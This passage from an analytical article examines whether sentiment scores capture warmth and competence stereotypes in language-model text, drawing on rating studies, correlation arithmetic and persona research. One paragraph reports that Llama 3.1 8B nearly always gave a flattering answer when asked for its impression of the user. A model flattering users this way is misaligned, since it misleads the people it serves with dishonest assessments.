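In 159 of the 1,633 pairs, about one in ten, the average ratings had opposite signs on different dimensions. In one tweet, the writer suggested that an American Hitler would probably be Donald Trump. Raters gave Trump −3 for trust, −3 for sociability and +2 for competence. A sentiment score would capture the hostility of such a tweet but not the power its writer attributes to the target.

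The instructions partly explain these ratings. Ayesh and colleagues defined competence to include power, influence and being in control, and told raters that a villain or a dictator counts as competent. One worked example gives Clinton +2 for competence because a tweet accuses her of hiding emails and lying, which takes planning. If raters had been asked only about skill or intelligence, they might have given fewer positive competence scores to people the writer hated, and competence might then have correlated more strongly with sentiment.

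The averages also show that opponents attacked the politicians' character more than their ability. In the 561 tweets against a target, the average rating was −1.4 for trust and −0.5 for competence. In the 262 supportive tweets, the averages were 1.7 and 1.4. (The other 31 were neutral.)

### Language models as raters

If language models could rate warmth and competence as people do, an auditor could score far more text than human raters could read. Ayesh and colleagues tested six models on the part of the dataset they had set aside. The table shows how often three of them, given no examples, chose the right category (low, neutral or high). It also includes BERTweet, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on the human ratings.

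| Model | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTweet, trained on the ratings | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 80% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 83% | 49% |
| Qwen3 4B | 79% | 74% | 64% |

All four models were least accurate on competence. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, did little better than always answering "low", which is the right category for 47% of the whole dataset. Giving the models examples often made them worse. Ayesh and colleagues found that, with examples, models put more weight on capital letters and exclamation marks, and more often took sarcasm literally.

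The task is difficult partly because people disagree too. On average, two raters chose the same category for competence only 52% of the time, compared with 63% for trust and for sociability. BERTweet's 74% is therefore respectable, since the model had to match an average of several people's opinions.

A different test had more encouraging results for at least one model. For *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025), two trained annotators rated the warmth and competence expressed in 300 examples of models' reasoning. GPT-4o matched their labels for 87% of the examples on warmth but only 65% on competence. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 99% and 97%. The two annotators agreed closely, which suggests that these texts were easier to judge than political tweets. The result doesn't show that Gemini would do as well on W&C-Sent, and both tests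 predate the strongest current models.

How the auditor phrases the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Deas and McKeown asked Llama 3.1 8B for its impression of the writer of a message, and its answers matched the intended trait 81% of the time for warmth and 65% for competence. When the message seemed to come from the user, who then asked "What is your impression of me?", both figures fell to 52%, about chance, and the model nearly always gave the flattering answer. An auditor should therefore ask about a third person and check the answers against a sample of human ratings before relying on them, especially for competence.

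### Random error

Random error in either score weakens a correlation by a predictable amount, given by the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

The split-half reliabilities of the ratings are 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence. A standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), gives reliabilities of 0.86, 0.81 and 0.72 for the average over all the raters. If the sentiment labels had no random error, the true correlations with sentiment would be about 0.77 for trust, 0.81 for sociability and 0.72 for competence. So competence ratings follow tone less closely partly because they are noisier.

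The same formula shows how much error it would take to produce Choi and colleagues' results. Suppose the true correlation between sentiment and competence were 0.6 in their texts as well. To reduce it to 0.014, the product of the two reliabilities would have to be:

(0.014 / 0.6)² ≈ 0.0005

If two scores each had a reliability of only 0.56, the product of their reliabilities would be 0.31, about 600 times as large. For warmth, the product would have to be about 0.07 to reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to 0.189, which is still very low.

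Random error is an even less likely explanation for these scores, because both programs always give the same text the same score and so have a reliability of 1. If error weakened the correlations, it must have been systematic, meaning that factors other than tone, warmth and competence consistently affected the scores.

### Human and automatic scoring

Similar arithmetic applies to this kind of error. If the errors in two programs are unrelated, the correlation between their scores is the true correlation multiplied by how well each program's scores correlate with the quality it is meant to measure. In the tests by Sheng and colleagues, VADER correlated at 0.74 with people's sentiment labels. If it did as well on the picture descriptions, the embedding scores would need these correlations with human ratings to produce the published results:

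warmth: 0.189 / (0.7 × 0.74) ≈ 0.36

competence: 0.014 / (0.6 × 0.74) ≈ 0.03

The figure for warmth is not unusual, since the expanded word lists correlated at 0.26 to 0.39 with human ratings of obituaries. Mediocre automatic scoring could alone explain the weak correlation between sentiment and warmth. But for it to explain the competence result, the embedding score would have to be almost unrelated to the competence people see in the text.

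W&C-Sent also shows how much the correlation depends on the scoring program. BERTweet's predictions correlated at 0.63 with the competence ratings, while those of a simpler model, based on which words a tweet contained, correlated at only 0.35. For trust, the figures were 0.77 and 0.44. Changing the scoring method can nearly halve the correlation on the same texts, but a drop from 0.6 to 0.014 is far larger.

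### Hostile tweets and neutral descriptions

The tone of a text is a good guide to how it portrays someone only if the emotional words are about that person. In the original collection of tweets, those words were often about someone or something else. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) compared sentiment with stance in 4,063 of the tweets, on five topics, and found that about 35% of supportive tweets and 33% of opposing ones were positive in tone. Cramér's V, which measures association between categories on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.12.

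For example, one tweet in the collection quotes a Bible verse about living in a peaceful place. Its tone is pleasant, but its attitude toward atheism, the assigned topic, is presumably unfavourable. Ayesh and colleagues excluded this tweet because it is not about a person. Their selection probably removed many tweets in which tone and attitude were largely unrelated.

The comparison isn't exact, because stance isn't the same as warmth or competence and Cramér's V isn't a rank correlation. It is still good evidence that sentiment can be almost unrelated to attitude in one set of tweets and closely related to perceived character in a subset chosen from it. The picture descriptions are probably more like the Bible verse than an attack on Clinton, since their pleasant words may refer to the clothes or the lighting.

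### A narrow range of tone

Even if the emotional words in the picture descriptions were about the person, the descriptions might vary too little in tone to produce a strong correlation. Height and weight, for example, are closely related among people in general, but much less so among people of nearly the same height. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, warned that restricting a trait's range in this way weakens its correlations with other traits.

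Suppose the standard deviation of tone shrinks to a fraction u of its original size, while the relation between tone and the other score stays the same. A correlation of r then becomes:

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

For a correlation of 0.7 to fall to 0.189, tone would have to vary about 20% as much in the picture descriptions as in the tweets. That seems possible, given the instruction to describe people objectively. For a correlation of 0.6 to fall to 0.014, tone would have to vary only about 2% as much, which is hard to believe when eight different models wrote the descriptions. Choi and colleagues don't report the spread of their sentiment scores, so checking either percentage would require access to the texts.

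The tweets have the opposite problem, because almost all of the 854 are clearly for or against a politician. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, stance accounts for about 56% of the variation in trust, 53% in sociability and 40% in competence. If the dataset had contained only supportive tweets, much of this variation would be gone, and the correlations with sentiment would probably be weaker. Ayesh and colleagues report only the combined correlations, although it would be easy to calculate them separately for supportive and opposing tweets.

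### Applying the projection formula to human ratings

Choi and colleagues compute each score by subtracting part of a text's similarity to the other set of words. Applying the same subtraction to human ratings shows what effect the formula could have even if the texts did not differ and the scoring had no errors.

Let W and C be people's ratings of warmth and competence, each expressed in standard deviations from its average. The formula replaces the competence rating with C − dW, apart from a scaling factor that doesn't affect correlations. If sentiment correlates at r_W with warmth and r_C with competence, and the two ratings correlate at r_WC, the correlation between sentiment and the new competence score is:

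(r_C − d·r_W) / √(1 + d² − 2d·r_WC)

Swapping r_C and r_W gives the correlation for the new warmth score. The table uses the W&C-Sent results, with sociability used as the measure of warmth, so r_W = 0.73, r_C = 0.61 and r_WC = 0.68.

| d | Sentiment and new competence score | Sentiment and new warmth score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
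| 0.9 | −0.06 | 0.24 |

If d is about 0.8, the subtraction almost eliminates the correlation between sentiment and competence but leaves a moderate correlation between sentiment and warmth. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern. The pattern arises because sentiment correlates somewhat more strongly with warmth than with competence, so subtracting enough of the warmth rating from the competence rating cancels the competence rating's correlation with sentiment.

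The missing value of d should be easy to find, because it depends only on Choi and colleagues' twelve words and their embedding model. They name the software library that supplied the model, so anyone could calculate d for the library's most popular models in a few minutes. If d were around 0.3, the formula would explain much less.

The formula also can't explain the whole difference, because with d = 0.8 the correlation for warmth would still be 0.33 instead of 0.189. Automatic scoring and the neutral texts probably account for the rest. Suppose that together they reduced the correlations of sentiment with both plain similarities to 47% of their values in the tweets, and that embeddings spread evenly in all directions. With d = 0.81, the formula would then give almost exactly the two correlations that Choi and colleagues report.

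This match is not evidence in itself, since two adjustable numbers can usually reproduce two results, but neither number is far-fetched. A reduction to 47% would follow if VADER correlated at 0.74 with people's judgements of tone and the plain similarities correlated at 0.63 with their judgements of the person. Ordinary scoring errors and a fairly large overlap between the two sets of words are therefore enough to reconcile the two studies, without assuming that either study's correlations are wrong or that sentiment and competence are independent.

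### The grid of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to test such explanations. They pointed out that every score combines a trait (the quality it is meant to measure) with a method (how someone measures it). Two scores may correlate because the traits are related or because the methods are similar. To find out which, researchers should measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in a grid.

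A valid score should correlate substantially with measures of the same trait that use different methods. This correlation should be higher than the score's correlation with measures of other traits that use different methods, and ideally higher than its correlation with measures of other traits that use the same method. The traits should also relate to each other in roughly the same way across methods.

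Many tests fail these requirements. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, from a study of schoolchildren, pupils' ratings of each other's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of each other's honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The most likely explanation is that the method of measurement influenced the scores more than the trait did. Someone who saw only one of the correlations could wrongly conclude that courtesy and honesty nearly always go together, or that courtesy isn't a stable trait.

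The studies of sentiment and stereotypes fill in a few parts of a similar grid:

| | Tone, rated by people | Warmth, rated by people | Competence, rated by people | Tone, VADER | Warmth, embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth, rated by people | 0.73 (tweets) | | | | |
| Competence, rated by people | 0.61 (tweets) | 0.68 (tweets) | | | |
| Tone, VADER | 0.74 (GPT-2 texts) | unknown | unknown | | |
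| Warmth, embedding | unknown | unknown | unknown | 0.189 (pictures) | |
| Competence, embedding | unknown | unknown | unknown | 0.014 (pictures) | unknown |

Ayesh and colleagues' correlation of 0.61 is between different traits measured by the same method, since people judged both. Choi and colleagues' correlation of 0.014 is between different traits measured by different methods, where Campbell and Fiske would expect the lowest correlations. So the two figures don't contradict each other, even before considering the difference in texts. The most useful missing correlations are those between the embedding scores and people's ratings of warmth and competence.

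A complete grid should also measure every trait with each method. Researchers could measure tone, warmth and competence with human ratings, with word lists, and with embedding axes that have words at both ends. This would give nine scores and 36 correlations between them for each kind of text. Campbell and Fiske advise making the methods as independent as possible.

Other researchers use this approach to check measurements of language models. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) recommends the grid for measures of generated text, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts it to 56 benchmarks. No published study appears to have filled in the grid for tone, warmth and competence.

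A first test could run VADER and the embedding method on the existing 854 tweets, which would change only the scoring and keep the texts the same. If VADER and the embedding competence score were almost uncorrelated on these tweets too, the scoring would be mainly responsible for Choi and colleagues' result. Repeating the test with plain similarities would show how much of the effect came from the formula.

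Having people rate the picture descriptions would keep the scoring method the same as in W&C-Sent and change only the texts. If their ratings of tone and competence also correlated at around 0.6, auditors could attribute the near-zero result more to VADER and the embedding score than to stereotypes.

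## Why agreement across texts can hide different group gaps

Even if a sentiment program matched people's ratings of warmth and competence as closely as the sentiment labels in W&C-Sent do, an auditor couldn't rely on it in place of those ratings, because two sets of scores can agree across texts but show different gaps between groups. The reverse is also possible, as two invented examples show.

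### A strong correlation without a sentiment gap

Suppose a model writes equally often about two groups, and stereotypes group A as warm but incompetent and group B as competent but cold. Texts about A average 1 for warmth and −1 for competence, and texts about B the reverse. Tone also varies from prompt to prompt, regardless of the group. It averages zero, has a standard deviation of 2, and raises or lowers both scores equally:

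warmth = tone + 1 for group A, tone − 1 for group B

competence = tone − 1 for group A, tone + 1 for group B

sentiment = (warmth + competence) / 2 = tone

The variance of a score is its squared standard deviation. Sentiment has a variance of 4, and warmth has a variance of 5, because the group difference adds 1. The covariance of two scores is the average product of their distances from their own averages. Sentiment and warmth have only tone in common, so their covariance is 4, and their correlation is:

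4 / √(4 × 5) ≈ 0.89

The calculation for competence gives the same result.

| Score | Average for A | Average for B | Group gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Competence | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Sentiment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.89 is higher than any that Ayesh and colleagues found between sentiment and their ratings. Yet the sentiment score misses a large stereotype. If tone follows a bell curve, a random text about A is warmer than a random text about B roughly 76% of the time. Collecting more texts would only give the auditor a more precise estimate of a sentiment gap of zero.

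Warmth and competence also correlate at 0.6 across these texts, even though the model stereotypes the two groups in exactly opposite ways. So the positive correlations between competence and the two parts of warmth in W&C-Sent (0.67 and 0.68) are not evidence that mixed stereotypes are rare.

If sentiment has no gap between two equally common groups and correlates with another score at r, the gap in that other score can be at most 2√(1 − r²) standard deviations.

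| Correlation with sentiment | Largest gap that sentiment could miss completely |
| --- | --- |
| 0.61 (competence in W&C-Sent) | 1.58 standard deviations |
| 0.73 (sociability in W&C-Sent) | 1.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 |

Even a correlation of 0.99 allows a gap that an auditor could detect with 200 texts per group. The largest possible gap occurs only if the group accounts for all the variation that sentiment leaves unexplained. Real gaps will usually be much smaller, but the correlation alone can't rule out a large one.

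### A correlation near zero with matching gaps

Two scores can also show the same group gap while barely correlating across texts. Suppose sentiment and competence both average 0.2 for group A and −0.2 for group B, and each score also contains random variation with a standard deviation of 2. If the random parts are unrelated, the scores have a covariance of 0.04 and a variance of 4.04 each, so their correlation is about 0.01.

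Both scores have a gap of 0.4 in favour of A, although they look unrelated from this correlation alone. With 1,000 texts per group, each gap would typically vary by only about 0.09 by chance, so both scores would almost certainly rank A above B.

Averaging has the same effect when there are many groups. The table is based on the assumptions that the true group averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, are the same for both scores, and differ from the measured averages only by the same random variation.

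| Texts per group | Expected correlation between the two scores' group averages |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |

Choi and colleagues' results for gender, where nearly uncorrelated sentiment and competence scores gave gaps in the same direction, resemble this example.

The two examples differ in where the covariance comes from. When a model writes about several groups, the covariance across all texts has two parts:

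total covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance of the group averages

With opposite stereotypes and a shared tone, the within-group part is 4 and the between-group part is 0. With small group effects and independent variation, they are 0 and 0.04. Texts about the same group usually differ far more than the group averages do, so the correlation across texts mostly reflects the within-group part, while a bias audit concerns only the between-group part. To avoid confusing the two, an auditor can calculate the correlation separately within each group and also report the gaps in sentiment, warmth and competence.

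### How much warmth and competence count

In the example with opposite stereotypes, the sentiment gap is zero because sentiment weights warmth and competence equally. If one counted for more, the warmth and competence gaps would no longer cancel. Psychologists have studied these weights by asking what determines people's overall impression of someone.

Researchers have mostly found that warmth affects impressions of people more than competence does. *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, a review of the research, reports that people judge warmth before competence and that warmth has more influence on their feelings and behaviour. Wojciszke, Bazinska and Jaworski (1998), in *On the Dominance of Moral Categories in Impression Formation*, argued that people decide whether to approach or avoid others mainly based on morality. In their experiments, a person described as cold made a bad impression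 even if the description also praised their competence.

The "moral" traits in such studies often included kindness and cheerfulness, so the results don't show which part of warmth matters. Brambilla, Sacchi and colleagues (2012), in *You want to give a good impression?*, separated morality from sociability. They told 112 Italian students that a fictitious people, the Ortandesi, would soon immigrate to Italy. Each student read that the group was high or low in morality ("honest", "sincere", "trustworthy"), in sociability ("friendly", "warm", "likeable") and in competence ("intelligent", "competent", "skilful"), then rated their overall impression of the group from 1 to 7.

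| Quality | Average impression if high | Average impression if low | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morality | 4.53 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Competence | 3.94 | 2.99 | 0.95 |
| Sociability | 3.86 | 3.07 | 0.79 |

Honesty mattered more than twice as much as competence, while friendliness mattered slightly less. *Moral Character in Person Perception*, another review, also finds that morality influences impressions more than social warmth does.

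Brambilla and colleagues found no significant interactions, so adding the differences gives an estimate of the impression a mixed description would make. A friendly but incompetent group would get 3.39 and an unfriendly but competent one 3.55. An honest but incompetent group would get 4.06 and a dishonest but competent one 2.88. A measure of overall impression would therefore show a stereotype contrasting honesty with ability quite clearly, but would barely show one contrasting friendliness with ability. The descriptions of the two accountants are closer to the friendliness contrast, since "kind" and "generous" convey little about honesty.

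The experiment may exaggerate the weight of morality. A story about a wave of immigration encourages readers to think about threats, and in a further experiment, perceived threat explained much of the effect of morality. Someone reading a reference letter for an engineer has good reason to care more about skill.

A sentiment program may also weight qualities differently from people. Brambilla and colleagues had 41 other students rate how favourable the trait words were, from −5 to 5. The average ratings did not differ significantly (4.02 for morality words, 3.88 for sociability and 3.50 for competence). Honesty therefore seems to matter more because of what readers infer from it than because "honest" is a more positive word than "skilful". VADER only adds up word ratings, so it would probably weight the three kinds of praise fairly similarly. A classifier trained on people's judgements of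 whole texts might give more weight to warmth.

The sentiment labels in W&C-Sent seem to depend more on warmth than on competence. By a rough calculation from the published correlations, sociability has nearly three times the weight of competence in the combination of the two ratings that best predicts the labels. The ratio is imprecise because the two ratings are closely related.

### Which mixed stereotypes sentiment shows faintly

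If w is the weight of warmth, the sentiment gap is:

sentiment gap = w × warmth gap + (1 − w) × competence gap

If warmth and competence have equal weight, the sentiment gap between groups disappears when the warmth and competence gaps are equal in size and opposite in direction. If warmth counts double (w = 2/3), it disappears when the competence gap is twice as large as the warmth gap and has the opposite sign. Putting more weight on warmth therefore only changes which mixed stereotypes sentiment scores fail to detect.

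Published ratings include examples of both. In *STEREOMAP*, Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023) asked GPT-3.5 how American society views various groups, on scales from 1 to 5. One cluster of groups, which included Asian, Jewish and rich people, averaged 3.86 for competence and 3.08 for warmth. Another cluster, of women and older people, averaged 3.03 for competence and 3.73 for warmth. In *Affective and Cognitive Orientations in Intergroup Perception*, human respondents used a scale that included negative numbers. They rated Germans at 3.04 for competence and 0.59 for warmth, and older people at 0.79 for competence and 1.60 for warmth.

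| Comparison | Warmth gap | Competence gap | Sentiment gap, equal weights | Sentiment gap, warmth counted double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian, Jewish and rich people minus women and older people (GPT-3.5) | −0.65 | 0.83 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| Germans minus older people (human respondents) | −1.01 | 2.25 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

Neither study scored texts for sentiment, so the sentiment gaps in the last two columns are calculated from the ratings. The difference between GPT-3.5's two clusters almost disappears when warmth and competence are weighted equally. Doubling the weight on warmth brings that difference back in the opposite direction and nearly eliminates the difference between Germans and older people.

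The reversal could be more harmful than a gap of zero. An auditor who found that a model wrote more positively about older people might conclude that the model did not harm them, or even try to correct a bias in their favour. But the higher score would come entirely from warmth, and the model would still portray older people as less competent.

Weighting also affects stereotypes that aren't mixed. A sentiment score with double weight on warmth shows two thirds of the difference between groups that differ only in warmth, but one third of the difference between groups that differ only in competence. An auditor would then need a larger sample to detect the competence gap, even if the underlying differences were equally large.

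### Groups with similar ratings but different descriptions

Sentiment scores can also miss a stereotype when neither group has a bad reputation for anything. For example, people in the survey by Nicolas and colleagues gave nurses and doctors similar ratings but described them in different terms.

Suppose 60% of a model's trait words for nurses concern warmth and 20% concern competence, with the reverse for doctors. Suppose also that direction, which shows how far favourable words outnumber unfavourable ones, is 0.8 on both dimensions for both groups. Multiplying each share by the direction and adding the results gives the overall favourability of these words:

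nurses: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64

doctors: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.64

The two professions have equal totals and equal direction scores. Only representativeness, the share of the description that concerns each dimension, shows that the model describes them differently.

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, tested whether this distinction also matters for language models. They took 87 social categories, such as "nurse", and collected related terms for each. For each term, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with it. They then used word lists to measure the direction and representativeness of warmth and competence in the answers. In a separate question, the model rated how positively American society views each group, from 1 to 5. (GPT-3.5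 returned only warnings for the category "Black", which left 86.)

They also tested SBERT, an embedding model. Because SBERT can't answer questions, they used the 50 words with embeddings closest to each term, after removing near-synonyms, and measured valence by whether the term was closer to positive or negative words.

The table shows how much of the variation in the models' own valence scores the stereotype measures explained.

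| Measures used | GPT-3.5 | SBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of warmth and competence | 14% | 11% |
| Direction and representativeness | 20% | 16% |
| Direction, representativeness and their interactions | 32% | 34% |

An interaction means that the effect of one measure depends on the other. When few of the characteristics in GPT-3.5's answer concerned competence, whether they were favourable made almost no difference to valence. When many did, moving from neutral to entirely favourable words raised valence by about 0.35 points on the five-point scale.

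The sum for nurses and doctors suggests why the interactions add so much. If a group's valence is roughly the total favourability of everything associated with it, each dimension contributes its direction multiplied by its representativeness. A sentiment score is also a kind of total, so it also depends on representativeness.

Even the fullest set of measures leaves about two thirds of the variation in valence unexplained. Some of this is probably error in the word lists, and some must come from other associations, such as illness or poverty, so a sentiment gap may have little to do with warmth or competence. The SBERT result is weaker evidence than the GPT-3.5 result because its valence score and list of associated words came from the same embeddings.

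In GPT-3.5's valence ratings, the direction of warmth had about twice the weight of the direction of competence (0.41 against 0.19), which is consistent with most psychology research. But when Nicolas and Caliskan used the model's descriptions to predict people's ratings of the same groups, competence had slightly more weight (0.35 against 0.26). That difference is small enough to be chance, so it's unclear which dimension had more weight in people's ratings.

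In GPT-3.5's answers, direction explained only 5% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence, even when the analysis allowed for a curved relationship. For example, the model associated engineers and musicians with almost equally favourable competence words, but it associated engineers with many more of them.

Surnames gave a similar result, which matters because many audits use names to signal a person's group. GPT-3.5's competence direction was 0.93 for surnames common among Hispanic Americans and 0.88 for those common among White Americans, which was not a statistically significant difference. But only 31% of the characteristics for the Hispanic surnames concerned competence, compared with 43% for the White surnames. An auditor who compared only direction would find no disadvantage for people with Hispanic surnames and would miss that the model mentioned their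 competence less often.

### Regional stereotypes in six models

The earlier examples of mixed stereotypes involve only a few groups, but a July 2026 study found them across a whole country. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six models for their impression of people from each of China's 34 provincial-level regions. The models rated each group from 1 to 5 on four warmth traits, such as "friendliness", and four competence traits, such as "ambition".

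In all six models, regions with higher warmth ratings tended to have lower competence ratings. The rank correlations ranged from −0.56 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, the only model without a statistically significant correlation. Competence ratings had an average correlation of 0.81 with regional GDP across the models, while warmth ratings had a weaker, negative correlation with GDP (−0.33).

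A negative correlation between warmth and competence makes groups look more alike when the two scores are averaged into a single scale. If warmth and competence vary equally and correlate at ρ, the standard deviation of their average is √((1 + ρ)/2) times that of either score. This factor is 0.47 for a correlation of −0.56, so the differences between regions would look less than half as large. For a correlation of −0.16, it is 0.65.

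Averaging warmth and competence into one score would hide regional differences in the ratings from GLM-5.2, one of the models. It gave people from Inner Mongolia an average of 4.05 for warmth and 3.25 for competence, and people from Shanghai 2.65 and 4.78. The two regions differ by about a point and a half on each dimension, but in opposite directions, so their overall averages are close, at 3.65 and 3.71. The overall averages for these two regions are also within 0.2 points of each other in the ratings from Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5.4.

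The table compares different ways of combining GLM-5.2's ratings for all 34 regions.

| Scale | Standard deviation across regions | Correlation with warmth | Correlation with competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth | 0.44 | 1 | −0.53 |
| Competence | 0.68 | −0.53 | 1 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Average with warmth counted double | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

When warmth and competence are weighted equally, the single scale preserves much of the competence ranking but almost none of the warmth ranking, because competence varies more between regions. When warmth is given double weight, the scale loses most of the competence ranking instead.

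Di and colleagues had the models rate groups directly; they didn't measure sentiment or have the models write descriptions. A model that rates people from Shanghai as cold might not describe them that way in a story. Direct ratings can also be crude. Wu, Li and Xue found in *SCoUT* that when a model rated 98 social groups directly, more than a third received identical warmth scores. Comparing the groups in pairs revealed finer differences. Such ties tend to weaken correlations, so Di and colleagues' ratings may understate how strongly the models contrast warmth with competence.

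Di and colleagues also had the models choose a romantic partner, a project collaborator, or someone to trust with an important matter from two people who differed only in their home region. The models tended to choose people from regions with higher incomes (an average correlation of 0.72), although they rated these people as slightly less warm. This suggests that models don't always give warmth priority, even in choices about relationships and trust. To interpret a sentiment gap, an auditor would have to estimate the weights of warmth and competence for each model and kind of text. Even with exact weights, the auditor couldn't recover the separate warmth and competence gaps, because many combinations of the two produce the same sentiment gap.

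## Stereotypes in text that is positive throughout

A sentiment gap can also be small because a model writes favourably about everybody. Language models begin as base models, which learn only to continue existing text. Developers then turn most of them into polite, helpful chat models, partly by having people grade answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. This training is likely to remove insults more reliably than stereotypes, because a grader can spot an insult in a single answer but would have to compare many answers to notice that a model tends to call older accountants kind and younger ones brilliant.

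*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in what models refuse to write. Its fill-in-the-blank prompts paired social identities with negative words such as "criminal" or positive ones such as "refined". For race, models refused 13.6% of the negative prompts and 3.4% of the positive ones. For social class and language, the two rates differed by at most one percentage point. *Aligning to What?* (2025) also concludes that training on human feedback does not adequately remove subtler biases.

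Sentiment differences between groups are often small. Wang and colleagues found few notable ones, although Llama 3.1 70B's texts about Asian people had a median score of 0.13, compared with at least 0.17 for every other ethnic group. The ranking of groups also varied by model. Among age groups, baby boomers had the highest median score in texts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the lowest in texts from Command R+.

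*From Minds to Models* (2026) reports a larger gap. Average sentiment scores for responses from GPT models ranged from 0.27 in the Middle Eastern condition to 0.60 in the European one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of the nine conditions had only 42 responses. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a range this wide about 7% of the time.

### Tone changes more than topic

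In their taxonomy study, Nicolas and Caliskan had three models list characteristics of 87 social categories, so the study can be used to compare chat models with a base model. They measured the valence of the characteristics from −1 to 1 and sorted them into 14 topics, such as morality, ability and health. They then compared the results with an earlier survey of people.

| | ChatGPT (chat) | Mixtral (chat) | Llama 3 (base) |
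| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average valence | 0.19 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Correlation with people in how common each topic is | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Correlation with people in the valence of each topic | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Llama 3's average was indistinguishable from zero. Both chat models had a positive average on all 14 topics, including health, where people's answers averaged −0.31 and ChatGPT's averaged 0.18. But all three models' most common topics were nearly the same as people's.

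Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that safety training may have made the chat models more positive. This is plausible, but Llama 3 also differs from the other two in its developer and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training. The high correlations show that topics such as ability are about as common overall in the models' stereotypes as in people's, but not that the models attribute the same traits to each group.

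A model with positive average scores may still treat groups differently. The published t-statistics imply that the groups' average valences had a standard deviation of roughly 0.28 for ChatGPT, 0.24 for Mixtral and 0.33 for Llama 3. The groups' averages were somewhat closer together for the chat models, but if they are normally distributed, about a quarter of ChatGPT's groups still had averages below zero. ChatGPT described poor people more negatively than rich people on most topics, a difference that a sentiment score could detect.

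Other differences had little to do with tone. The characteristics ChatGPT gave for women more often concerned sociability, and those for men more often concerned assertiveness, although their valence was similar. It often described heterosexual people as "normal" or "average". If training removed every unfavourable remark, such differences would show up only in representativeness, the share of each description that concerns a given dimension.

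That share can depend on how much the model writes. In the lists, 7.8% of the first characteristics concerned sociability, compared with 17.5% of the fiftieth, while ability was more common near the beginning. A one-sentence description may therefore contain less about warmth than a longer one from the same model. Longer descriptions may also be more positive, since *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that profiles of imaginary people became more positive as the model supplied more of the detail.

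### Favourable words that distinguish groups

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) was an early demonstration that positive descriptions can carry stereotypes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote personas, which are descriptions of imaginary people, in response to prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The personas covered 15 groups, combining five races or ethnicities with three genders. Each model wrote 15 personas per group for each of six prompts, for a total of 2,700 across both models.

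To find the words that distinguished a group, Cheng and colleagues compared its personas with those of an "unmarked" group, meaning one that people treat as the default and seldom name. They used White people as the default for race and men as the default for gender. For each word, they calculated:

log-odds ratio = log(odds of the word in the group's personas / odds of the word in the default group's personas)

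They adjusted the odds using the word's frequency in the other personas, which stops rare words from getting extreme values by chance. They then divided the result by its standard error and kept words that scored above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. For a combined group such as Asian women, a word had to pass both comparisons. "Petite" qualified because it was more common in their personas than in both those of White people and those of men.

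The average VADER score was 0.93 for GPT-3.5's personas and 0.83 for GPT-4's, and VADER compresses differences in this range. None of the distinguishing words that Cheng and colleagues list has a negative sentiment score. They don't report average scores for each group in their main text, so it is unclear whether a sentiment audit would have found a gap between groups.

Many of the words nevertheless fit familiar stereotypes. Those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", and those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous". The words that distinguished White personas were mostly plain descriptions of colouring, such as "blonde" and "freckles". A warmth or competence score would probably miss most of this, because the words describe appearance.

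Personas of Black women often mentioned "strength" and "resilience", which would probably raise their competence scores. But Cheng and colleagues argue that constantly portraying Black women as resilient makes hardship seem normal, and they cite research linking this portrayal to psychological distress. An auditor who treated a high competence score simply as a good sign would overlook these concerns.

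Some distinguishing words are expected when a prompt names a group, since someone asked to write as an Asian woman may well mention her heritage. Cheng and colleagues therefore also compared the models' personas with texts that people had written in response to the same kind of prompt about Black and White people. The personas contained more words from published lists of stereotypes about these groups, but none of the harsher ones, such as "lazy" and "violent". However, the word count is a crude measure, since GPT-3.5 used words from the list of Black stereotypes, such as "tall" and "athletic", more often for White people than for Black people.

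Cheng and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to reduce bias overlooked favourable stereotypes. The closest criterion in a rating guide from OpenAI was whether an answer "denigrates a protected class", which a compliment usually doesn't do. The guide was for other versions of the models, so its influence on these personas is uncertain.

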